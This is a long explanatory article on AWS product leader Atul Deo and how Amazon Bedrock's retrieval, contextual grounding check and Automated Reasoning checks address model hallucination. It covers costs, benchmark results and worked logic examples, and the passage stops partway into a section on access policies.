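# Atul Deo on hallucination, grounding checks and automated reasoning in Amazon Bedrock

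## Who Atul Deo is and what Deo has said about hallucination

Atul Deo has served as general manager, and later as director of product, of Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to AI models. Bedrock's customers are companies that want to build models into their own software, such as a support chatbot or a tool that reads loan applications. They need to know how far they can trust what a model writes, and Deo is one of the people at AWS who have discussed this publicly.

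The models in question are mostly language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, one small piece at a time. A model produces a sentence by the same process whether or not it has the relevant information, so a wrong answer reads as smoothly as a right one. A hallucination is a fluent output that is false or has no support in the material given to the model. An output can meet one of these conditions without the other. A chatbot summarizing an insurance policy might add something true that appears nowhere in the policy, or it might repeat a clause that the insurer has since withdrawn. BetaKit's *Wrong answers only* covered a panel discussion in which Pradeep Prabhakaran, a manager at the model developer Cohere, called hallucination "really an inherent characteristic" of language models. If that's right, a company selling models has to manage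 the problem rather than wait for it to disappear.

Bedrock is a managed service, so AWS runs the models and customers call them from their own software without managing any infrastructure, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs*. Some of the models are Amazon's, and many come from other developers, including Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. Bedrock Guardrails is a set of configurable checks that screen what goes into a model and what comes out. Of the checks listed in AWS's *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, two address whether an answer is true, and the rest do other things, such as blocking topics or words or removing personal details. The contextual grounding check scores whether a given source supports an answer and whether the answer addresses the question. Automated Reasoning checks translate an answer into logic and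 test it against formal rules.

A chatbot that gives the wrong year for a film does little harm. If an insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a policyholder that the policy covers flood damage, the insurer may face a disputed claim and questions from a regulator. The same mistake may also reach thousands of customers before anyone notices. Najaaf (2025), in slides for AWS, lists regulatory noncompliance and hallucinations among the results of careless deployment, followed by legal liability and lost trust. Adam Selipsky, then chief executive of AWS, worried in 2023 about results that "look right when they're wrong", as CIO Dive reported. A customer asking about a policy usually can't spot the error because they don't already know the answer.

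### Career

Deo started out as a software developer and worked at Yahoo before joining Amazon in 2014, according to *Atul Deo*, an undated profile from the machine-learning podcast TWIML AI. Deo first worked in corporate development at Amazon, leading acquisitions. In 2018 Deo moved to the AWS machine-learning team as a product manager and helped launch or grow Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text, and Contact Lens, an add-on to Amazon's call-center product, Connect. Deo then worked on CodeWhisperer, a programming assistant, and was a director of product management by the time AWS launched it in mid-2022.

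Deo was general manager of Bedrock by July 2023 and director of product by July 2025. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Exclusive with Amazon Bedrock chief Atul Deo* (2025) overstates Deo's position. The vice president responsible for Bedrock had been Vasi Philomin, who left in 2025, and another vice president, Rajesh Sheth, took over some of Philomin's duties, as CRN's *AWS Loses Generative AI GM And Amazon Bedrock Leader* reported. Deo was a senior product person who knew the service in detail but was not its top executive. Deo's role in late 2026 is unclear because the July 2025 title is the latest one with a date.

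### Statements from 2022 and 2023

The earliest relevant text, which predates Bedrock, is *Introducing Amazon CodeWhisperer, the ML-powered coding companion*, AWS's launch post for its programming assistant. Deo and a colleague, Ankur Desai, wrote that the model's accuracy was "directly proportional to the size of the training data", and that models of this type "can also learn some unwanted patterns". The first claim is imprecise, because accuracy tends to rise with more data but not in proportion to it. Their remedies for the unwanted patterns all work outside the model. One tool scans code for security holes, another flags suggestions that closely resemble particular training data, and a filter removes code that looks biased. The post doesn't discuss hallucination, though such assistants are known to invent functions. Deo also presents CodeWhisperer in an undated podcast episode on Podbean.

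Deo gave at least three long podcast interviews about Bedrock in 2023. The first, TWIML AI's *The Enterprise LLM Landscape with Atul Deo* (2023), was released on July 31. Its topics included hallucination and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means finding relevant passages in a document collection and giving them to the model along with the question. The published description lists those topics but not what Deo said about them. AWS sponsored the podcast, and TWIML AI put promotional copy for Bedrock on the episode's page. The last of the three, Eye on AI's *#160 Atul Deo* (2023), was released on December 6 and includes about five minutes on retrieval. Its description doesn't give Deo's opinions either.

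The best source for Deo's own words on accuracy and retrieval is a press release from September 13, 2023, in which Pinecone (2023) announced that its database would work with Bedrock. Pinecone makes vector databases, which store text so that a program can search it by meaning and are common in retrieval systems. The company promised that customers could "drastically reduce hallucinations". Deo made the milder claim that techniques like RAG "have the ability to deliver more accurate generative AI responses", and said the integration would help "deliver relevant responses". Deo gave no figure and didn't use the word hallucination. The integration wasn't generally available yet, so Deo was describing what it ought to do. A prepared quotation in a partner's publicity is very weak evidence on whether retrieval works, but it does show that AWS was putting retrieval forward as a remedy in 2023.

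In the remaining podcast, an hour-long conversation that accompanies Voicebot's *Amazon Bedrock GM Talks Generative AI Model Choice, Titan LLM, and Customer* (2023), Deo explained why Amazon builds its own models when Bedrock already sells other companies'. Deo gave the example of a customer who keeps running into problems, "say, accuracy", while trying to deploy a customer-service chatbot. Deo said that having its own model lets Amazon "roll up our sleeves and actually fix that issue ourselves" instead of depending on a partner.

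Here inaccuracy is a defect in the model that its builder can work on. That helps customers who choose Amazon's models. But Deo also insisted in the same interview that no single model would suit every use, and AWS can't retrain a model that belongs to Anthropic or Meta. For those models, AWS can improve the input, as retrieval does, or inspect the output. AWS had little to offer for inspecting output when Deo was giving these interviews. The contextual grounding check arrived in July 2024, and the preview of Automated Reasoning checks followed that December.

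### The July 2025 interview

Deo's fullest public comments come from a conversation with John Furrier of theCUBE, the streaming studio of the technology publisher SiliconANGLE, at an AWS leadership event in July 2025. SiliconANGLE published two articles based on it. According to the summary in theCUBE's *AWS Mid-Year Leadership Summit 2025* (2025), they discussed many topics, including observability (being able to see what a running system is doing) and automated reasoning. Deo was there to promote six months of product launches, so his remarks deserve the same skepticism as any seller's, and the useful ones are those that admit a difficulty.

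In one such admission, Deo said that models keep improving but "customers won't deploy them unless the economics pencil out". SiliconANGLE then listed ways Bedrock lowers costs, such as storing the repeated part of a prompt so that the customer doesn't pay full price for it each time, or routing easy questions to a cheaper model.

Deo didn't apply the point to accuracy checks, but it plainly bears on them. Retrieval lengthens the prompt, and customers pay by length. A check on the finished answer is a further computation, and the user may have to wait for it. Suppose a check costs *k* per answer, the model gets a share *p* of its answers wrong, the check catches a share *r* of those, and each error that gets through costs the company *L*. Ignoring false alarms, the check pays for itself when

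*k* < *p* × *r* × *L*

With made-up numbers, if 2% of answers are wrong and the check catches half of them, it's worth paying up to one hundredth of *L*, the average loss from a wrong answer, to check each answer. For an insurer that loses $200 on an average wrong answer, the limit is a generous $2 per answer. For a film-trivia bot, it is close to zero. False alarms raise the cost because somebody has to read the flagged answers, and a slow check may be unusable in a live conversation even if it's free. Deo's rule suggests that companies will buy checks where mistakes are expensive and will want to skip them elsewhere.

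Some of the savings could also make checking more necessary. Routing sends questions to weaker models, which may get more of them wrong. Deo described distillation in the other article, SiliconANGLE's *Model mashups and AI agents* (2025): the customer supplies perhaps 30 or 40 prompts, AWS generates ten times as much synthetic data from them, and a small model is trained on a large model's responses. If the large model hallucinates and nobody filters its responses, the small model is trained on the mistakes.

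Cost has remained one of AWS's main concerns since. In August 2026, Ryan Ries of Mission Cloud, a firm that helps companies adopt AWS, still attributed Bedrock's popularity to its economics (Haranas, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock ‘Economics’ And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads*). On December 1, AWS announced new cost controls and model routing (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls and smart model*). The routing can cut the cost of running models by up to half compared with sending every request to the strongest model, according to EconoTimes (2026, *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls and Up to 50% Lower AI*).

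Deo also discussed agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering one question. Deo's example was a mortgage startup whose Bedrock agents collect documents, scan them for errors and guide borrowers through underwriting. The chance of an error grows with each step. If each of ten steps goes right 98% of the time, and the steps fail independently, all ten go right only about 82% of the time. AWS already keeps logs of Bedrock activity, but in SiliconANGLE's paraphrase, Deo also conceded that this was only a start. Companies would also need agent evaluation, lineage tracing and rollback tools, "the equivalent of Git history for autonomous workflows". Git is software that programmers use to keep every past version of a project, with a record of who changed what.

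Agent evaluation means running an agent on test tasks and scoring both its results and the steps it took, since an agent can reach a right result by a bad route. Lineage tracing means recording the document, model and earlier step that each output came from. If the mortgage agent reports the wrong income for a borrower, a reviewer can trace the figure to a misread payslip, or find that it came from no document. Rollback means returning the system to its state before the mistake, which works well for a database entry but badly for a letter the borrower has already opened.

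Evaluation can happen before an agent goes live, but lineage and rollback are for cleaning up after an error has got through. Deo's request for them is slightly at odds with the idea that checks will stop hallucinations beforehand, and it is more realistic. AWS moved in this direction at its re:Invent conference in December 2025, when it added features called Policy and Evaluations to AgentCore, its toolkit for running agents, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Kelly (2026) reported in *Trust and security top of mind as AWS CEO Matt Garman outlines* that, a year later, governance and observability were central to the agent strategy that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, presented.

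Deo said much less about the checks themselves. Deo mentioned retrieval only as an early example of using several models in one workflow, because it needs an embeddings model (one that turns text into numbers so that a program can compare meanings) as well as the model that writes the answer. The quoted remark on Automated Reasoning is a single sentence comparing the feature with the formal methods AWS has long used to check access permissions. The 99.9% confidence figure beside it is the journalist's wording, not Deo's. SiliconANGLE also cites Lori Beer, chief information officer of JPMorgan Chase, as evidence that banks like the idea, but Beer's quoted words date from the previous year's re:Invent and concern "cyber resilience" rather than hallucination.

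### Who spoke for the checks

None of Deo's published quotations from these years contains the word "hallucination". Deo may well have defined the term or said how common the problem is in the three Bedrock podcasts, which total nearly two and a half hours, but the written extracts are too short to tell.

There is also no known statement by Deo from the launch of either check. When AWS introduced contextual grounding in July 2024, its responsible AI lead, Diya Wynn, talked to the press (Crouse, 2024, *AWS Summit*). A colleague named Mishra explained the feature to SiliconANGLE (2024) and extended the definition of hallucination to cover an answer that is faithful to a company's data but doesn't address the question. Garman previewed Automated Reasoning checks at re:Invent that December. The accompanying AWS press release quoted Swami Sivasubramanian, vice president of AI and data. In the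 fuller text printed in BigDATAwire's *AWS Advances Amazon Bedrock with AI Safeguards and Workflow Tools*, he named "hallucinations and cost" among the top challenges for companies trying to get generative AI into production.

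## Retrieval and grounding checks: tying answers to a company's documents

Deo endorsed retrieval in 2023. Retrieval puts relevant text in the prompt, so a model that has never seen an insurer's current policy can copy the wording instead of guessing at it. The insurer can also change the answers by editing a document, without retraining the model. Knowledge Bases, Bedrock's managed version of RAG, retrieves the text before the model answers, and the contextual grounding check inspects the answer afterwards.

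### How Knowledge Bases answers a question

A company prepares its documents before anyone asks a question. It can connect them from web pages, Amazon's S3 file storage or a workplace tool such as SharePoint, according to AWS. Software then extracts the text and splits it into passages. An embeddings model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and a vector database stores the vectors with their passages.

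When a question comes in, the same embeddings model turns it into a vector *q*. The database then looks for the passages whose vectors *d* are closest to *q*. A common measure is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and is near 0 when they are unrelated. "Can I get my money back?" should be close to a passage about refunds even if they share no words. The service puts the closest passages into the prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer that cites them.

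Any of these steps can fail. AWS's default parser handles only text, so it can miss a table of fees that exists only as an image. Splitting can separate a rule from its exception, so the search might return a passage saying the policy covers water damage but not the next one, which excludes floods. Similarity measures topic, so a passage can be on topic without containing the answer. If the collection has no answer, a plain nearest-match search still returns the closest passages.

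The model can then mishandle good passages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-step RAG systems, attributes the remaining hallucination to insufficient passages, documents that contradict each other, and models overlooking material in the middle of a long prompt. Adding extra passages can therefore increase hallucination. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), researchers asked models about things that didn't exist in the supplied documents, and most models invented answers more often as the documents got longer. Rates varied widely between models. GLM-4.5 invented nothing at the shortest length, about 32,000 tokens (word fragments), though that test had relatively few questions. At 128,000 tokens, the small model Granite-4-Tiny invented answers 96.3% of the time.

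The citations are meant to let readers catch such mistakes. AWS describes them as "minimizing the risk of hallucinations". That is too strong, because a model can cite a real document for a claim the document doesn't support.

### What retrieval leaves behind

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how often that happens. They started with 950 questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, and had a second model ask two follow-ups to each. The models had to cite sources for their factual claims. Except in coding, an automated judge looked up the sources, in full text where it could, and checked individual claims against them. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest rate in the study. For GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode, search reduced the rate from 53.8% to 38.2%.

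Search reduced bad references much more than it reduced claims that the cited source didn't support. On the research questions, it cut Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still failed to support 29.5% of the claims. For GPT-5.2, that figure was 51.6%. A reader who only checks that the cited paper exists would miss most of these unsupported claims.

A 30% error rate is a poor estimate for a company's support bot, because Fan and colleagues deliberately chose obscure questions, their models searched the open web instead of a curated collection, and the models often couldn't open the PDFs they found. More capable models within a family also hallucinated less, so error rates have probably fallen since. The study does show that a strong model can still make many unsupported claims when it has access to sources.

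Blue Guardrails' *Hallucination Detection Comparison* describes a test closer to a company's situation. Seven models answered 69 questions that healthcare professionals had sent to drug information centers, with official European Medicines Agency documents as context. Human annotators found unsupported text in 24% to 65% of the answers. Blue Guardrails sells a hallucination detector and built the benchmark, so it had an incentive to make it hard. Still, the test pairs real questions with authoritative documents, which is how Knowledge Bases is meant to be used.

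In May 2024, two months before AWS released its grounding check, Stanford researchers reported that legal research tools still hallucinated even though they used retrieval. One tool did so more than 34% of the time, according to The Stack's coverage of the AWS launch. *SoK* puts the worst rate at 33% and adds that vendors had claimed otherwise. Those products are too old to be evidence about current ones, but they explain why a cloud provider already selling retrieval would want to sell a second check as well.

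### The contextual grounding check

The check takes three inputs: a source, the user's question and the model's answer. In a RAG system the source is normally the set of retrieved passages. The check returns a grounding score *g* for the answer's support in the source and a relevance score *r* for its fit to the question. The company sets a threshold for each, anywhere from 0 to 0.99, and the answer passes only if

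*g* ≥ *t*<sub>grounding</sub> and *r* ≥ *t*<sub>relevance</sub>

If either score is too low, the guardrail replaces the answer with a message the company wrote in advance. A company can also log the result and let the answer through, which is a sensible way to see what the check would block before it starts blocking answers.

AWS's launch post, *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), demonstrates this with a bank's list of fees. The list includes a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments but has no entry for credit card transaction charges. When the user asks for the transaction charge, the model gives an answer the list doesn't support, and the guardrail blocks it for low grounding. In the documentation's version of the example, the wrong answer is 23.99%, the late payment charge. Because that figure appears in the source, a check that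 only looked for matching words and figures could easily miss the error.

In the post's other example of a blocked answer, a user asks about transaction charges on a checking account, and the model replies with the monthly fee. The guardrail blocks this reply because it is grounded in the bank's document but irrelevant to the question. The same document also lists a 1% transaction charge for international transfers, which is arguably the answer. The customer still gets a refusal, because a check on the output can block a bad answer but can't supply the one the model missed.

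AWS hasn't published how the check calculates its scores. It says only that the check uses machine learning and needs no preparation by the customer, unlike Automated Reasoning checks, for which an expert must first help write rules. AWS's current documentation, *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, gives limits of 100,000 characters for the source, 1,000 for the question and 5,000 for the answer. The check processes text in chunks, and one relevant chunk is enough for the whole answer to count as relevant, even if the rest is irrelevant.

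The documentation lists summarization, paraphrasing and question answering as supported uses. Customers choose between two tiers. Classic, the default, works in English, French and Spanish and doesn't support conversational uses. It also lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences. If the source lists a fee of $10 a month and the chatbot answers $120 a year, Classic may lower the score because the source doesn't state the annual total. The Standard tier accepts reasoning and conversational answers, and AWS says it scores differently worded versions of the same answer more consistently. The documentation gives no accuracy figure for either tier.

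### Supported by the source, or true

In *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications*, Amazon employee Gupta (2024) gives an example of what the grounding score measures. Gupta set the grounding threshold at 0.85 and the relevance threshold at 0.5, used an excerpt from Amazon's 2023 shareholder letter as the source, and asked what Amazon is doing in quantum computing. The model replied with information about Amazon Braket, the company's quantum computing service. The reply was relevant, but the excerpt didn't mention Braket or quantum computing, so the guardrail scored the reply 0.01 for grounding and blocked it.

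Gupta then loaded the whole letter into a Knowledge Base and asked again. The system answered a question about generative AI, which the letter discusses, but gave the preset refusal to the quantum computing question.

Gupta calls the blocked reply a hallucination, and it was one under the usual definition, because the source didn't support it. But the central fact in the reply was true, since Braket is a real service and Amazon does work on quantum computing. The model presumably drew on its training data. A score of 0.01 means that the excerpt offers almost no support for the answer, not that the answer has a 99% chance of being false.

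Blocking it may well be the right policy for a bank that wants its chatbot to quote the bank's fee list. A figure from the model's training data is a liability even when it happens to be correct, because nobody at the bank can tell which figures are correct. But a research assistant that refused to mention Braket would be annoying.

The reverse case, in which a false answer passes, is worse. Suppose the bank raises its monthly fee from $10 to $12 but forgets to remove the old list from its Knowledge Base. A customer asks about the fee, the search finds the old list, and the model answers "$10", with a citation. The answer is false but matches the source, so it should score high on both measures and pass. A better detector wouldn't help, because nothing in the check's three inputs shows that the fee has changed. If the search returns both lists, the guardrail combines them into a single source,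 according to AWS's documentation, and the check has no stated way to give the newer one priority.

The grounding check moves part of the problem into document management. Someone has to maintain the collection, delete expired documents and resolve contradictions. AWS's launch post defines grounding as an answer being "factually correct based on the information provided in the reference source", so an answer that repeats an error in the source can still count as grounded.

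### The 75% claim

AWS's launch post says the product "Filters over 75% hallucinated responses for RAG and summarization workloads". VentureBeat also reported more than 75%, but Digiday's *Amazon adds tools for scaling generative AI applications* said "up to 75%" and attributed the figure to Amazon's tests. AWS's wording makes 75% a minimum, while Digiday's makes it a maximum. AWS's wording is the one to use, and the company has kept using it. It still appeared in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock security, privacy, and responsible AI* in August 2026, although the main product page, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, gave percentages for other checks but not for this one in April.

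The launch post doesn't identify the test's questions, models or thresholds, or who decided what counted as a hallucination. It quotes one customer, the Spanish insurer MAPFRE, which runs a RAG chatbot. MAPFRE credits Guardrails with filtering harmful content, blocking certain topics and protecting personal data, but doesn't mention hallucination.

The most important missing number is the false alarm rate, the share of good answers that the check blocks, because a check that blocks every answer filters 100% of hallucinations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and a check catches 75 of them but also blocks 10% of the 900 good answers. The share of bad answers reaching users falls from 10% to about 3%, but 90 of the 165 blocked answers were good. False alarms matter more as the model improves. If a better model hallucinates only 20 times in 1,000, the same check blocks 15 bad answers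 and 98 good ones.

Matt Wood, then an AWS vice president, made a more careful claim to VentureBeat, saying that the check "materially reduces the chance" that a hallucination reaches a user. That is easy to believe, but how much it reduces the chance, and how many good answers the check blocks, will depend on the company's documents and thresholds.

### Tests of grounding detectors

Blue Guardrails ran the AWS check and six other detectors, including its own, on the 483 drug-information answers. The AWS check classified 62.3% of them correctly, the best result among the six rival tools. The lowest score in that group was 53.6%. Blue Guardrails' own product scored 94.4%, but the company also built the test, which is reason for great caution about that figure.

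The AWS check's 62.3% accuracy is only about seven points better than flagging nothing. Blue Guardrails points out that flagging every answer would score about 45%, which implies that flagging none would score about 55%. Blue Guardrails picked the threshold that gave the best F1, a measure that combines what share of hallucinations a detector catches with what share of its flags are right. The check might have scored somewhat higher with a threshold chosen for accuracy.

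This result is compatible with AWS's 75% because the two figures measure different things. With 45% of answers hallucinated, a check that caught 75% of the hallucinations would be only 62.3% accurate if it also flagged about 48% of the good answers. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that AWS's figure could be true on hard material even if the product were close to unusable there.

Comparable detectors have scored higher in other tests. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a detector catches and the share of supported claims it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The paper's own small model scored 75.7%, IBM's Granite Guardian 76.5% and MiniCheck-7B 77.4%. A version of MiniCheck was also among the six tools that scored no more than 62.3% on the drug documents. The measures aren't identical, but a gap that size suggests that the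 material being checked affects the score at least as much as the choice of detector.

A threshold copied from a tutorial may not work on a company's own documents. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports that detector scores are generally uncalibrated, so a threshold of 0.5 might catch 90% of hallucinations in one dataset and 60% in another. AWS suggests starting at 0.7 for conversations on the Standard tier and tells customers who switch tiers to test their thresholds on their own data. That advice applies to other companies too. A company would learn more from testing on a few hundred real answers, labeled by someone who knows the documents, than from any published percentage.

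The AWS check is known to be less reliable in long conversations. Caylent, an AWS partner, built a chatbot for a legal services firm and used the check to score each reply, as described in its *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. The check did well on short, isolated questions, but as conversations went on, scores fell even for well-grounded replies. Caylent found that grades from a Claude model were more stable and switched to those, but it published no figures, and stable grades can still be wrong. A partner has little reason to embarrass AWS, which makes the complaint more credible, though Caylent also sells the kind of custom work it recommends. The Classic tier doesn't support conversation anyway, and the Standard tier may have fixed some of these problems.

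Another problem with Caylent's setup was that it passed the whole conversation history to the check as the source. If the chatbot made something up in its second reply and repeated it in its fifth, the earlier reply could count as support. Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of incorrect references from a first answer turned up again later. Leaving the model's own replies out of the source would be safer, but the check would lose some context.

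Microsoft sells a similar check, groundedness detection, which can also rewrite the answer, an option AWS's grounding check lacks. In Microsoft's example, the source mentions version 2.2 of a product, the model writes 2.1, and the service corrects the number. The customer gets an answer instead of a refusal, but the correction can itself be wrong. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared deleting unsupported claims with replacing or rewriting them. Rewriting left more hallucination than deletion, according to all three of the AI models used as judges. In one failure, a method that substitutes sentences from the source replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu. The judges' estimates of how much rewriting helped ranged from 1.5 to 28 percentage points. Microsoft's service is optimized only for English. It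 also shares the problem of outdated documents, and in *Groundedness detection* Microsoft tells customers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

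## Automated Reasoning checks: testing an answer against formal rules

Some wrong answers describe the source correctly and then misapply it. A chatbot might say that leave requires full-time status and a year of service, then approve leave for an employee who has worked there for eight months. The contextual grounding check might give that answer a low score, but a score can't prove that a conclusion breaks a rule. AWS built Automated Reasoning checks to provide that proof. It previewed them at re:Invent on December 3, 2024, and made them generally available on August 6, 2025.

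Language models first translate the question and answer into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tests the translation against the company's rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* acknowledges that the translation "may contain errors" but calls the solver's step mathematically sound. Soundness means that whatever a checker declares valid is valid. Here, that holds only relative to the rules and only if the translation is right.

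### Turning a document into rules

The company first uploads a document, such as a chapter of its HR handbook. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends sentences with a clear condition and outcome, such as one granting leave after "at least 12 months of continuous service". A sentence like "Refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis" contains no rule for the software to formalize.

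The formal policy consists of variables and rules that language models extract from the text. Each variable has a name, a type (true or false, a number, or one item from a fixed list) and a description in plain English. Most rules are if-then statements about the variables. AWS calls the descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation, because the models later use them to match a customer's words to a variable. If the description of *tenureMonths* is just "How long the employee has worked", a model may turn "2 years" into 2 instead of 24.

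For long or wordy documents, AWS suggests first having another language model rewrite the text as if-then rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that this model can "hallucinate rules not present in the source" or drop exceptions. A hallucination could therefore end up in the rules meant to catch hallucinations, so someone has to compare the rewritten text with the original.

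To help the reviewer, a fidelity report splits the document into single statements, links each rule to the statements behind it, and scores the policy from 0 to 1 for coverage and for accuracy. The links, which AWS announced in February 2026 in *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, let an HR manager who can't read logic see which sentence a rule came from. A separate quality report flags rules that conflict and variables that no rule uses.

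Next, the software generates test scenarios from the rules, and the reviewer marks whether each could really happen. The reviewer also supplies sample questions and answers, with the finding each pair should produce, to test the translation as well as the rules. When the tests pass, the company saves a fixed version of the policy and attaches it to a guardrail.

### From an answer to a finding

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and claims. The premises are the facts taken as given, usually from the question, and the claims are what the answer asserts. If *P* is the policy, *A* the premises and *C* the claim, AWS's four logical findings correspond to the answers to two questions.

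| Finding | Can *P*, *A* and *C* all be true? | Can *P*, *A* and not-*C* all be true? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALID | Yes | No | The claim must be true |
| INVALID | No | Yes | The claim must be false |
| SATISFIABLE | Yes | Yes | The claim depends on something unstated |
| IMPOSSIBLE | No | No | The premises or the rules contradict each other |

There are three other findings. TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS means the models disagreed about what the text meant. NO_TRANSLATIONS means some or all of the text matched no variable. TOO_COMPLEX means the job exceeded the processing limits.

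The preview had a cruder set of findings. At the December 2024 launch, AWS described Valid and Invalid findings, with "Mixed results" when an answer produced both. AWS's *Minimize generative AI hallucinations with Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning checks*, a walkthrough from the preview period, lists Valid, Invalid and No Data. An answer that relied on an unstated assumption could be labeled Valid, with the assumption listed as a suggestion. By general availability, such answers had their own label, Satisfiable, according to AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). This was an improvement, because a busy developer may well read "Valid" and ignore the suggestions.

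The company also sets a confidence threshold for the translation, from 0 to 1. The confidence score is the share of models whose translations mean the same thing. Suppose there are five models (AWS doesn't publish the number) and four produce equivalent translations. That translation scores 0.8, which is enough for a definite finding at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. Any translation below the threshold adds a TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS finding. AWS ranks this finding as the most severe and uses the most severe finding as the overall result, so a single differing translation can apparently make the whole result ambiguous.

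Raising the threshold reduces the risk of a wrong translation but leaves more answers unchecked. AWS advises customers to improve their variable descriptions before lowering the threshold.

### A leave policy, worked through

Suppose an employee is eligible for leave if and only if they are full-time and have at least 12 months of service. Let *F* mean full-time, *m* the number of completed months, and *E* eligible. The rule is

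*E* ↔ (*F* ∧ *m* ≥ 12)

where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∧ means "and". In the if-then style that AWS recommends, this takes two rules:

(*F* ∧ *m* ≥ 12) → *E*

¬(*F* ∧ *m* ≥ 12) → ¬*E*

where → means "implies" and ¬ means "not". A full-time employee with eight months of service asks about leave, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The translation is

Premises: *F* = true, *m* = 8

Claim: *E* = true

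Since 8 is less than 12, the second rule makes *E* false, but the claim makes it true. No assignment of values satisfies the policy, the premises and the claim together, so the finding is INVALID. The check also returns the rule that the answer broke, and the company's software can pass that rule to the model and ask it to rewrite the answer.

The second rule is easy to leave out because "full-time employees with at least 12 months of service are eligible" doesn't literally exclude anybody else. With only the first rule in the policy, the same wrong answer would be SATISFIABLE. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* doesn't address this. Its example has one rule, that employees with a year or more of service get parental leave, and an answer granting leave after three months is INVALID. That result requires the rule to mean that only those employees get leave, which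 it doesn't say. Human readers assume the "only" without noticing, but an extraction model might not.

Suppose the employee mentions being full-time but not how long they have worked there, and the chatbot still says yes. The claim is true if *m* = 20 and false if *m* = 5, so the finding is SATISFIABLE, and the check returns a scenario of each kind. The solver has proved that the stated facts don't determine the answer, so the chatbot should ask about length of service.

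A translation error can make the check reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. Suppose an employee writes "I work 40 hours a week and I've been here 14 months", and the chatbot correctly says they are eligible. If the models set *F* to false, the solver rejects the answer. Accepting a wrong answer is worse. AWS's best practices include a sample description of the full-time variable, with an instruction to set it to true when users mention working 40 or more hours a week. That is reasonable for most people, but someone on a part-time contract who has been doing a lot of overtime could write the same sentence. If the company defines full-time by contract, the correct value is false, yet the check would return VALID along with a proof. All the models use the same description, so they might well produce the same translation, giving a confidence score of 1.0.

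A wrong translation can also produce the right finding. If the models mark the full-time employee with eight months as part-time, the result is still INVALID. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), a paper on work done partly during an internship at AWS, calls translation "an independent point of failure" and says a solver's verdict can't distinguish between two translations that lead to the same verdict. AWS's tests compare the expected finding with the actual one, so a test can pass with a wrong translation. Reviewers should therefore read the translations of passing tests too.

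Finally, suppose the extraction model turns "at least 12 months" into "more than 12 months":

*E* ↔ (*F* ∧ *m* > 12)

A full-time employee with exactly 12 months is eligible under the handbook, and the chatbot says so. The translation is perfect, but the check rejects this correct answer because the formal rule requires more than 12 months. It cites that rule even though the company never wrote it.

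AWS's own documentation contains this mistake. In *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, the source document requires "12+ months of tenure", but the corrected rule grants leave when *tenureMonths* > 12. Elsewhere on the page, a suggested extra rule denies leave at 12 months or fewer. The best-practices page has the same mismatch in an example labeled "GOOD". These are only teaching examples, but if AWS missed the difference, an HR reviewer could too.

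The solver makes no mistake in any of these variants. The 40-hour error comes from the language models and the description they follow. The 12-month error comes from extraction, and it remains because a reviewer approved it.

### Documented limits

A VALID finding covers only what the variables capture. If the chatbot writes "You're eligible, and your leave will be fully paid" and the policy has no variable for pay, the check can prove the first half but can't evaluate the second. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the claim might pass. The check will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the company's software has to inspect that list.

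The checks also only return findings and never block anything. The customer has to write software that uses those findings to determine whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. Without that software, the feature provides no protection.

Automated Reasoning checks work only in US English and only on complete answers, so a chatbot that displays its reply word by word can't check the reply before users see it. The checks don't detect off-topic answers or attempts to manipulate the model. Source documents can have up to 50,000 characters, roughly 8,000 words, and a company has to split anything longer. Every variable adds to the delay, and arithmetic with exponents or irrational numbers may be too complex. AWS charges for each validation request whatever the result, so customers pay even when the finding is TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. They also pay someone to maintain the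 rules.

### Deo's comparison with permissions

"We've used formal methods to validate permissions for years," Deo told SiliconANGLE in July 2025. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving what a system will or won't do. The journalist gave IAM Access Analyzer as an example and added that AWS was now applying the methods to language. IAM (Identity and Access Management) controls who can do what in a customer's AWS account, and a mistake in an access policy can expose private files to the whole internet.

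An access policy is a list of statements. Each one allows or denies certain users an action on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. A request succeeds if at least one statement allows it and none denies it:

access = (*A*₁ ∨ *A*₂ ∨ …) ∧ ¬(*D*₁ ∨ *D*₂ ∨ …)

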